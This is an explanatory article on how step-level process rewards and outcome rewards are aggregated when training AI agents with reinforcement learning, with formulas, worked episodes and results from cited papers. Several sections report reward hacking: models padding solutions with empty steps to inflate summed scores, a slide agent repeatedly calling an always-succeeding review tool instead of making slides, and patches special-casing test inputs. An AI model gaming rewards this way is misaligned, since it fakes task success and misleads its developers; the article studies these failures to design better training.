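# Combining step-by-step process rewards with outcome rewards when training AI agents

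## What are process rewards, outcome rewards and aggregation functions?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a reward scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a file editor, a search engine or a command line. An outcome reward scores the end result of an attempt, and a process reward scores a single step along the way. Training on both requires an aggregation function, which is a rule that combines the step scores and the final result into the quantity that training maximises. The choice of function matters because the same scores can make a behaviour more likely under one function and less likely under another.

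### An agent's episode

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms of reinforcement learning to describe a coding agent trying to fix a bug in a software project. The state $s_t$ holds everything relevant at step $t$: the project's files, the bug report, the conversation so far and the output of earlier tool calls. The action $a_t$ is one tool call, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. The action produces the next state. The whole sequence, from bug report to final patch, is an episode (also called a trajectory or rollout), and in the paper's experiments it has at most 50 actions.

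A step, for an agent, is one such action together with the reasoning before it. Research on mathematical reasoning, which supplied much of the early evidence on step rewards, uses the same word for one line of a written solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a typical mathematical solution at 500 to 30,000 or more tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), all in a single piece of text. Agent episodes span ten to more than a hundred turns. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In mathematics, the next state is the existing text plus what the model just wrote. An agent's next state also depends on what a tool or web page returns, which can vary between runs, and the agent sees only part of that state. A rule that works on short algebra solutions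 may therefore not work for agents.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

Li and colleagues give their agent an outcome reward of 1 if the final patch passes a set of held-out tests and 0 otherwise. This is also a verifiable reward, because a program computes it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks work only for tasks with a test suite or a known answer, and that many of them produce only one score at the end. Where no check exists, an outcome reward model can estimate the quality of the result.

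A process reward model (PRM) takes the task, the earlier steps and the newest step, and outputs a score for the newest step. The meaning of that score depends on how the model's developers labelled the training data. Liu and colleagues separate labels for correctness (whether the step is sound) from labels for value (how likely success is from that point). The two can differ. For example, when an agent is fixing a bug, opening an unrelated file is not a mistake, but it leaves the chance of success about the same.

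*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses another variant. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from that point on counted as incorrect, even if it would have been reasonable on its own. So a score of 0.8 may mean that a step is probably sound, that the episode will probably succeed, or that probably nothing has gone wrong yet.

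The same paper shows why process rewards are useful. On grade-school mathematics problems, outcome and process supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but differed in how often correct answers came with reasoning errors. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, with no human solutions to imitate, made reasoning errors in at least 12.4% of the problems they got right. The best process-based method reduced this to 3.8%. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained only on final answers reached 5.5%, so the two kinds of supervision are less distinct than their names suggest.

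Step scores come from four main sources.

**Human labels** are expensive to collect at large scale. The best-known collection, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), has about 800,000 step labels over 75,000 mathematical solutions after filtering.

**Sampled continuations.** Here a model finishes the task many times from step $t$ onward, and the step's score is the share of those attempts that end correctly. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the formula:

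$$c_t = \frac{\text{correct continuations from step } t}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), an early example of the method, reports that labels from four continuations per step were 86% accurate on grade-school problems. For the software task of writing tests that expose bugs, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that 404 of 450 step labels agreed with human judgement. However, the score depends on the model that writes the continuations, and a strong model may recover from a bad step. For agents, files and tools must also be restored to the state they were in.

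A prompted language model can act as a **judge** and score steps directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for a system that searches documents before answering, and human auditors agreed with 84% of the judge's labels across 50 episodes. A second audit used a frontier model and measured agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, but it fits the expectation that judges are least reliable on steps with the least to check.

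*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses rules to check each step against the input and output types declared for the operation. These checks don't rely on a model's predictions, so an agent has one less thing to game, but the rules cover only what someone has been able to specify.

Human labels and sampled continuations remain the most common sources for training step verifiers, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs.

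### From rewards to an update

The learner needs a single quantity to maximise, and the standard one is the return, the sum of all rewards in the episode:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also includes a discount that shrinks later rewards, but training for language models usually leaves it out. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, fit both kinds of reward into this formula. With an outcome reward alone, every term except the last is zero and the return equals the outcome. With step rewards, the return is their sum. Adding up is therefore what happens by default when a developer hands step scores to a standard learner, whether or not anyone chose it.

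An action cannot change rewards that came before it. Learners therefore often credit a step only with its reward-to-go, the part of the return from that step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

A raw total says little without a point of comparison. A success on a task that the agent nearly always solves is no news, while a success on a task it nearly always fails is worth learning from. The comparison point is the baseline. Ideally it equals the value of the state, which is the average reward-to-go that the current agent would collect from there:

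$$b(s_t) = V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$$

Subtracting the baseline gives the advantage:

$$A_t = G_t - b(s_t)$$

The advantage then sets the direction and strength of the update. If $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

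The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and a zero advantage leaves them unchanged. Suppose the agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time, and in this episode it fixes the bug and gets an outcome reward of 1. If the baseline is 0.3 at every step, every action in the episode has an advantage of 1 - 0.3 = 0.7. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value.

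### A group average or a learned critic

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, who train coding agents, write the advantage of episode $i$ in a group of $K$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

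where $R_i$ is the episode's reward, $\mu$ the group's mean, $\sigma$ its standard deviation (dividing by $K$, not $K-1$) and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to rare results, which some researchers regard as a bias and remove.

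If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group's outcomes despite hours of computing. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason for adding a second signal, because two failed attempts both score zero even if one found the right file and the other achieved nothing.

In its usual form with an outcome reward, GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token of an episode. A learned critic avoids this. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, trains a second network to predict the value of each state from the returns that earlier episodes collected. The advantage of a step can then be its own reward plus the change in predicted value:

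$$A_t \approx r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicts 0.6 before an edit and 0.2 after it, the edit has an advantage of −0.4, even if the episode later succeeds. Using a critic requires keeping another large model in memory, and according to the textbook, researchers have not yet settled on good ways to train a critic on top of a language model.

A critic and a process reward model (PRM) are easy to confuse because both assign a number to each step. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and training uses that prediction as a baseline, whereas it uses the PRM's score as a reward. The two are more similar when the PRM's labels come from sampled continuations, because those labels also estimate the chance of success from a given point.

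### Credit assignment and reward hacking

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result. Suppose the coding agent quickly finds the faulty function, then makes an edit that breaks something else, and the tests fail. If all steps share one advantage, the good search and the bad edit receive the same penalty. In Zhang's example, an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake. Conversely, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that an episode with faulty steps may still earn a reward if it happens to reach the right answer.

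Li and colleagues measure a step's contribution directly. They restore the project to its state before the step, sample a different action, let the agent finish from there, and subtract the new result from the original one. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of the tasks (mean of three random seeds, standard deviation 0.6 points), compared with 36.7% for outcome-only GRPO with the same running time. However, all the training runs start from the same base model, and the method needs an environment that developers can easily rewind. Zhang adds that a step's credit depends on the alternative action used for comparison and on what the agent does afterwards. Scores from critics, PRMs and judging models are proxies for this comparison unless they have been calibrated against it.

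Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Suppose a PRM gives high scores to edits that come with a clear and confident explanation. An agent can then raise its reward by writing better explanations without fixing the bug. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PRMs can give high scores to incorrect solutions that read fluently. Training tends to make this worse. Pan and colleagues explain that as the model changes, its text moves further from the examples the reward model learned from, so the scores become extrapolations. Outcome rewards can also be hacked (a patch can special-case the inputs that the tests use), but a PRM gives the agent a score to exploit at every step. The aggregation function determines how much an inflated step score raises the agent's overall reward.

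### Three choices under one name

The word "aggregation" covers three decisions that a developer can make separately.

One choice is how to combine the step scores over time, such as by taking their sum, mean, minimum or product. The textbook lists several such methods for scoring finished solutions, which need only one number each, but in training every step needs a learning signal. A developer can combine the scores from the whole episode into one number and give it to every step, or combine the scores separately from each step onward, as reward-to-go does with a sum.

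Another decision is how to combine the process term with the outcome. The simplest way is a weighted sum, $R + \lambda P$, where $R$ is the outcome reward, $P$ the reduced process score and $\lambda$ the process weight. *ConsensusBench* (2026), which scores a reasoning solution by the share of expected intermediate results it reaches, tries both a linear mixture and a rule that puts the outcome first. A stricter option is a gate, which counts the process term only when some condition holds, usually success. Wu and colleagues add their term to the outcome but keep it small enough that every passing episode scores above every failing one. Their term comes from comparing whole episodes, so they have no step scores to reduce, which shows that how to combine the rewards is a separate decision from how to reduce step scores.

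The remaining decision is where to combine the outcome and process signals. Wu and colleagues combine them in the reward, so each episode has a single number before GRPO compares it with the group. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* combines them in the advantage. It normalises the outcome within the group, separately subtracts the average process score of the failed episodes from each failed episode's own score, and then adds the two parts. The order affects how strongly each signal counts after normalisation. "Outcome plus process" fairly describes both methods but omits most of what a reader needs to reproduce either one.

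### Four episodes of one task

To compare the rules, suppose an agent attempts the same task four times and a PRM scores every step between 0 and 1.

| Episode | Result | Outcome reward | Number of steps | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 1 | 3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 |
| B | Success | 1 | 4 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 |
| C | Failure | 0 | 8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| D | Failure | 0 | 3 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 |

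## How can a list of step scores become one number?

Episode C failed, although each of its eight steps scored 0.8. Whether it ranks above or below the successful episode A depends on how a developer reduces the step scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ to one number. Six rules cover most current practice. The table is for step scores between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | Range | Effect of one more step | Idea of quality |
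|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t s_t$ | 0 to $T$ | Rises by the new score | Total amount of good work |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | 0 to 1 | Rises if the new score beats the current mean | Quality of a typical step |
| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ | 0 to 1 | Never rises; falls if the new score is the lowest so far | A chain is as strong as its weakest link |
| Product | $\prod_t s_t$ | 0 to 1 | Falls unless the new score is exactly 1 | Chance that every step is right |
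| Last score | $s_T$ | 0 to 1 | The new score replaces the old one | Verdict on the finished attempt |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 0 to 1 | Never falls; rises if the new score is the highest so far | One decisive step is enough |

scorio, a Python library for choosing among sampled answers, implements every rule here except the sum and uses the last score by default.

### What the rules assume about the scores

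If you average the step scores, good steps can offset a bad one. If you take the minimum, only the worst step counts, so the lists (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) both become 0.2.

The product has the most precise interpretation. It is the probability that the whole episode is free of errors if each score is the true probability that its step is right, and either errors are independent or each score is conditional on all the earlier steps being right. The product shrinks as an episode gets longer, even when every step scores high. Three steps at 0.98 give 0.94, while 64 steps at 0.98, about the length of the SWE-bench episodes mentioned earlier, give 0.27. The geometric mean, which is the $T$-th root of the product, removes this effect and gives 0.98 for both.

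Using the last score makes sense when each score already accounts for everything before it. If the eight scores in episode C estimate the chance that the episode will succeed, the final estimate of 0.8 is the right summary, and the product, about 0.17, counts the same doubt eight times. If the scores instead give the chance that each step is sound, 0.17 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the whole episode is sound, assuming the steps are independent, and 0.8 is far too high.

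### The four episodes under each rule

| Episode | Result | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | Success | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | Failure | 6.4 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | Failure | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

None of the six rules places both successes strictly above C. The sum and the minimum put C first, and the mean ties it with A. The product puts C between A and B, while the last score and the maximum tie it with B. The geometric mean also places C above A, at 0.80 to 0.79.

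Episode B is the main difficulty. None of its four steps scores higher than the matching step in C, so a rule can rank B above C only by penalising C for its extra steps. Multiplying the step scores does penalise them, but C would need at least eleven steps at 0.8 to fall below B.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for each step. *SCI-PRM* (2026), which covers scientific problems solved with tools, ranks finished attempts by the sum of their step scores minus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per step (here $\lambda$ is not the process weight). With $\lambda = 1$, the four episodes score −0.6, −1.4, −1.6 and −1.8, which is the right order. But that value works because it was chosen after seeing the results, and it means every imperfect step lowers the total. An agent that gave up after one step with a score of 0.5 would get −0.5 and rank above all four.

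Step scores alone therefore cannot replace the outcome. The PRM gave no step in C a low score, and combining the scores adds no information. A single test result would distinguish C from the successes.

### Choosing the best of many answers

The rules come from best-of-N selection, where that test result is missing. A model writes N answers to one question, a reward model scores them, and the system submits the highest-scoring answer. Nobody knows at that point which answers are correct, so the system needs one number per answer to rank them.

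*Let's Verify Step by Step* compared the product with the minimum on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, with 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. Its labellers could mark a step as neutral, so each rule has two results:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral steps count as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral steps count as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The results differ by at most 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. The team chose the product and noted that it is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

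*Math-Shepherd* adopted the minimum without testing alternatives. When its PRM chose among 256 solutions to each problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 93.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 44.5% on the same 500 MATH problems. An outcome reward model reached 91.8% and 40.4%, and majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, reached 88.0% and 39.4%. A PRM can therefore select well with the minimum, but other rules might work as well or better.

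In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell and colleagues (2024) compared the minimum, the product and the last score on mathematics problems and found that the last score did best. They say earlier work found the minimum best, although the product has the highest figure in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They attribute the difference to their PRM having learned from the share of sampled continuations that succeeded, rather than from human labels that marked steps as right or wrong. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) likewise found that the last score did poorly with PRMs trained on human labels and much better with PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels.

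A PRM resembles an outcome reward model when only its last score is used, but in Snell and colleagues' experiments it selected better answers than a separately trained one. They suggest that learning to score steps may mainly improve the model's internal representation of a solution, even if the system later ignores most of the scores.

### Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Based on this explanation, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the last score for PRMs trained on sampled continuations, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a judging model. The paper's detailed results only partly support this advice. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, most of them mathematical, when each PRM chose among eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model.

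| PRM | Source of step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Sampled continuations | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Sampled continuations | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Humans | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations, where a judge agreed | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

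Using the last score works best for only one of the three PRMs trained on sampled continuations. That advantage disappears when a 72-billion-parameter model writes the answers. The same PRM then gets 69.3 with the last score, 69.5 with the product and 69.4 with the minimum. The argument about what the scores mean still seems sound, but it is a poor guide to which method will do best in any particular comparison.

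The choice of PRM mattered more than the choice of rule. Across the eleven PRMs compared, the median gap between the best and worst rule was 1.0 point, and the largest was 4.1. Majority voting reached 66.2, and only the team's two new PRMs beat it under any of the three rules.

The rules may also differ less in practice than their formulas suggest. For four of the PRMs Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of answers. In those answers, the minimum and the last score are the same, so using the minimum to check the process mostly checks the final answer.

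Other recent comparisons also found small differences, but the best rule varied. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that the last score and the product gave average results within about a point of each other for each of three models writing the answers. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the maximum did poorly and the mean did slightly better than the other rules, but kept the minimum as its default because one error invalidates a proof. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best among five rules on problems that combine images and text.

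Two rules can have similar average accuracy but choose different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product and the geometric mean using the same solutions and the same scores from a Qwen PRM. Both rules got 447 of 500 GSM8K questions right, and on MATH they got 372 and 369. Yet they picked different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K questions and 216 of the MATH questions.

Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, had the PRM score the edited copy, and put the copy among the 32 candidates. Removing a factor below 1 raises the product, so an incomplete solution can outscore a complete one. In all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 26.7 points, and for the Qwen PRM it was too small to be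 statistically clear.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written solutions rather than agents. Papers on agents more often use sums and means. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on data-analysis agents, calls these the typical choices. *SeekJudge* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, averages the step scores so that an episode gets no extra reward for being longer. One plausible reason for using sums and means is that agents can often recover from a mistake. An agent that opens the wrong file can open another, as may have happened at the weak second step of episode B, whereas a false line in a proof invalidates whatever depends on it. None of these papers compares its choice with the alternatives on agent tasks.

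### Training with different rules

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) compared rules for combining step scores during training. They taught a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to write step-by-step solutions, then trained it with PPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. A PRM trained on human labels scored the steps, and the language model received the mean, product, maximum or minimum of those scores as a single reward at the end of the solution. A fifth version instead used an outcome model, which in this study estimated whether the solution contained any faulty step.

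Taking the maximum step score worked best on GSM8K, raising accuracy by 33% relative to the model before reinforcement learning. Taking the product also helped there. On MATH, every PRM rule lowered accuracy, while the outcome model raised it by a relative 18% or so. The team cited the poor results of the mean and the minimum as evidence that the choice of rule matters.

This result shows that the same PRM can help or hurt depending on the rule, but it is weak evidence for ranking the rules. The model was small, and its accuracy was so low that a large relative gain could mean only a few more problems solved. In a side experiment, the model scored 2.6% on MATH after training with the product on MATH alone. Batch sizes and learning rates also differed between the rules. The team also clipped rewards at 0.7, which probably gave many solutions the same reward under the maximum, since one good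 step is enough to reach the cap.

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) ran a cleaner test on medical questions, changing only the rule for combining step scores. With the mean, the PRM reward climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. The model could dilute a weak step by adding strong ones. With the minimum, accuracy stayed above the starting point, the opposite of the 2023 result.

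### Why a good selection rule can fail in training

A rule for combining step scores can rank ordinary answers well and still have a loophole that is exploited only in training. In best-of-N selection, the rule doesn't affect which answers the model writes, only which one is chosen. If the model writes an answer that exploits the rule once in a million attempts, a sample of eight will almost never include one. In training, a single high reward makes that kind of answer more likely, so it turns up more often and earns more reward.

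Selection also uses only the order of the scores, while training uses their size. Suppose one developer trains on the product and another on its logarithm, which is easier to compute for long episodes. Both rank the four episodes identically, and both would select A. GRPO treats them differently:

| Episode | Result | Advantage from the product | Advantage from its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | +1.67 | +1.43 |
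| B | Success | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| C | Failure | −0.19 | +0.23 |
| D | Failure | −0.92 | −1.34 |

The product makes the failed episode C less likely, while the logarithm makes it more likely. No best-of-N experiment could reveal this difference, because the two rules always select the same answer. Both rules also make episode B less likely, even though it succeeded.

A single number per episode also discards the detail that step scores were meant to add. In *SeekJudge*, every step of an episode shares one advantage, just as with an outcome reward. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that this kind of reduction loses step-level credit and that one biased score can distort the reward for the whole episode. The alternative is to keep each score at its own step. *Math-Shepherd* did this in training, although it used the minimum score for selection. Its PPO learner received a reward after each step, so it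 in effect maximised the sum of those rewards.

*Math-Shepherd* also shows that a PRM can lose its advantage over majority voting as the model it scores improves. Before reinforcement learning, using the PRM to choose among 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model gave 37.3% accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, against 35.1% for majority voting. After training with rewards from a PRM of the same kind, PRM selection gave 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. The paper suggests that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model. Snell and colleagues saw a similar decline when they applied their PRM to a model they had fine-tuned to revise its answers, which they attributed to the change in the kind of text it had to score. In their survey of the literature, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs often beat outcome models at selection and search, but that their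 advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

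## Why does adding up step scores reward useless steps?

A standard learner maximises the sum of an episode's rewards, so every step with a positive score raises the total, whether or not it helps with the task. Suppose a coding agent has already fixed the bug and then opens a file it has read before. If the PRM gives that step 0.8, the total rises by 0.8λ, where λ is the process weight. Opening the file ten more times at the same score adds another 8λ. Only the number of steps the agent may take limits how much it can gain this way.

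Adding up step scores can reward useless steps even when the PRM makes no mistakes. Rereading a file is harmless, so a high score is reasonable whether the PRM estimates correctness or value. But when the scores are added, each harmless step increases the total reward, even if it doesn't help finish the task.

Agents already take many useless steps, which training can then reinforce. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search. In 83% of the attempts, the agent could have dropped at least one tool call or merged it with a neighbouring one. Overall, the agents could have skipped 68% of their calls without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

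### How small must the process weight be?

With an outcome reward $R$ of 0 or 1, the return under a sum is

$$G = R + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

The four example episodes then compare as follows.

| Episode | Result | Return | With λ = 0.1 | With λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 1 + 2.4λ | 1.24 | 1.72 |
| B | Success | 1 + 2.6λ | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| C | Failure | 6.4λ | 0.64 | 1.92 |
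| D | Failure | 1.2λ | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The failed episode C gets a higher total reward than the successful episode A when 6.4λ > 1 + 2.4λ, that is, when λ > 0.25. It gets a higher total reward than B when λ exceeds about 0.26.

A general bound follows from the worst case. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a success has a return of at least 1, even if every step scored 0. A failure has a return of at most $\lambda T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest number of steps an episode can have. Every success is therefore certain to outrank every failure only if

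$$\lambda < \frac{1}{T_{\max}}$$

λ must stay below 0.125 for episodes of up to eight steps, and below 0.02 with the 50-action limit in Li and colleagues' coding experiments.

Keeping λ under the bound keeps successes ranked above failures, but useless steps still raise the total reward. At λ = 0.1, B outranks A, even though B's second step is weak, because B has one more step. Adding a useless fourth step with a score of 0.8 would raise A's total from 1.24 to 1.32.

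A small λ also gives little protection against useless steps when all attempts at a task fail. The outcomes are then equal, so only the process scores distinguish the attempts. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels λ almost exactly, so training favors longer failed attempts about as strongly at λ = 0.02 as at λ = 0.2.

### The early diagnosis in mathematics

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed what this incentive does in practice. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on MATH. In the notation used here, their objective was

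$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets the size of that penalty. The team weighted the step scores by 1 and the outcome by 5, which is equivalent to λ = 0.2. At that weight, the bound holds only for solutions of up to four steps.

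The PRM learned from sampled continuations. A stronger, 7-billion-parameter model continued from each step eight times, and the step counted as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that contributes nothing will usually pass this lenient test, as long as the stronger model can still solve the problem afterwards.

During training, the number of steps and the length of the solutions rose sharply, and accuracy fell far below its starting point. In one example, the model was asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which contain no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps shrank to an emoji and single words such as "ready" and "nothing", which the PRM scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even these low scores added to the sum. The solution's return was 146.42. A correct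 answer could account for at most 5 of that, and no step can score above 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

The team then tested the reward without any training by padding a written solution in three ways: adding empty lines such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence. Solutions with empty lines or a repeated middle step got much higher summed PRM scores than the original.

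Subtracting a penalty for each step did not solve the problem. An added step still raises the total reward whenever its score exceeds the penalty, and solutions with any of the three kinds of padding could score higher than the original.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to remove the reward for padding. The Clip mechanism picks a threshold η and replaces each step score with

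$$r_t = \min(s_t - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step that scores at or above the threshold earns nothing, and a step that scores below it loses the difference. An agent can therefore no longer gain by adding steps, however high they score.

The Delta mechanism pays the difference between a step's score and the next one:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} s_t - s_{t+1} & \text{if } t < T-1 \\ s_{T-1} & \text{if } t = T-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

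The final step gets no process reward because the outcome already judges it. Adding the payments from step $t$ onward makes all the later scores cancel:

$$(s_t - s_{t+1}) + (s_{t+1} - s_{t+2}) + \dots + (s_{T-2} - s_{T-1}) + s_{T-1} = s_t$$

The reward-to-go is thus $R + \lambda s_t$ for any step before the last and $R$ for the last step. The return for an episode of two or more steps is $R + \lambda s_1$, because only the first score remains. The table shows both mechanisms on the four episodes, with η = 0.7 and before multiplying by λ.

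| Episode | Result | Sum | Clip | Delta payments | Delta total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 2.4 | −0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0 | 0.9 |
| B | Success | 2.6 | −0.5 | 0.6, −0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.8 |
| C | Failure | 6.4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.8 |
| D | Failure | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.7 |

C loses its large advantage under both. With λ = 1, outcome plus Clip gives 0.9, 0.5, 0 and −0.9, which is the right order. But Clip alone still ranks C first, because the PRM gave none of its steps a low score.

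Clip has the opposite weakness. Since a step can only lose reward, a long success with many mediocre steps can score lower than a short failure. Each step can lose up to η, so ruling this out for every possible episode requires $\lambda < 1/(\eta T_{\max})$, which is not much looser than the bound for a plain sum. An agent can also avoid every penalty by giving up after one safe step.

Delta handles length better. Only one step score remains in the total, so any λ below 1 keeps the reward for every success above the reward for every failure, regardless of the number of steps. Delta also credits a step with its own score instead of the scores of any padding that follows. But it doesn't penalize padding, and an empty step with a score of 0.98 still gets more credit than a useful but uncertain step with a score of 0.6. Delta also subtracts in the opposite order from potential-based shaping,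 so that method's guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged doesn't apply.

The MATH accuracies below are percentages. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward used in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
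| Outcome + summed step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome + normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome + normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Outcome + Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Simply adding up the step scores ruined the model within one pass through the data. Normalising the scores only delayed the damage, while Clip and Delta both prevented it. Training with summed scores also collapsed in the later PURE experiments, which were in mathematics as well.

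The benefit over the outcome reward alone was much smaller. Combining Clip and Delta added 0.86 points to greedy accuracy and 1.15 to sampled accuracy. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, greedy MATH accuracy changed by −0.42 to +0.86 points, and sampled accuracy rose by 0.41 to 1.84 points. Without any process reward, drawing eight solutions per question instead of one raised the small model's greedy accuracy by 1.46 points. The evidence that Clip and Delta stop padding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that step scores improve the final model.

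### Padding with tool calls

For a tool-using agent, the equivalent of an empty line is a call that always succeeds and changes nothing. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that made slide presentations and received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. Its tool for reviewing slides reported success whatever state they were in. After 200 training steps, the agent completed 96% of its tasks. After 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 of its turns and produced no slides, for a total reward of 0.35. The average training reward had improved from about −0.95 to about −0.1 in the meantime, so the failure was not visible in the reward curve.

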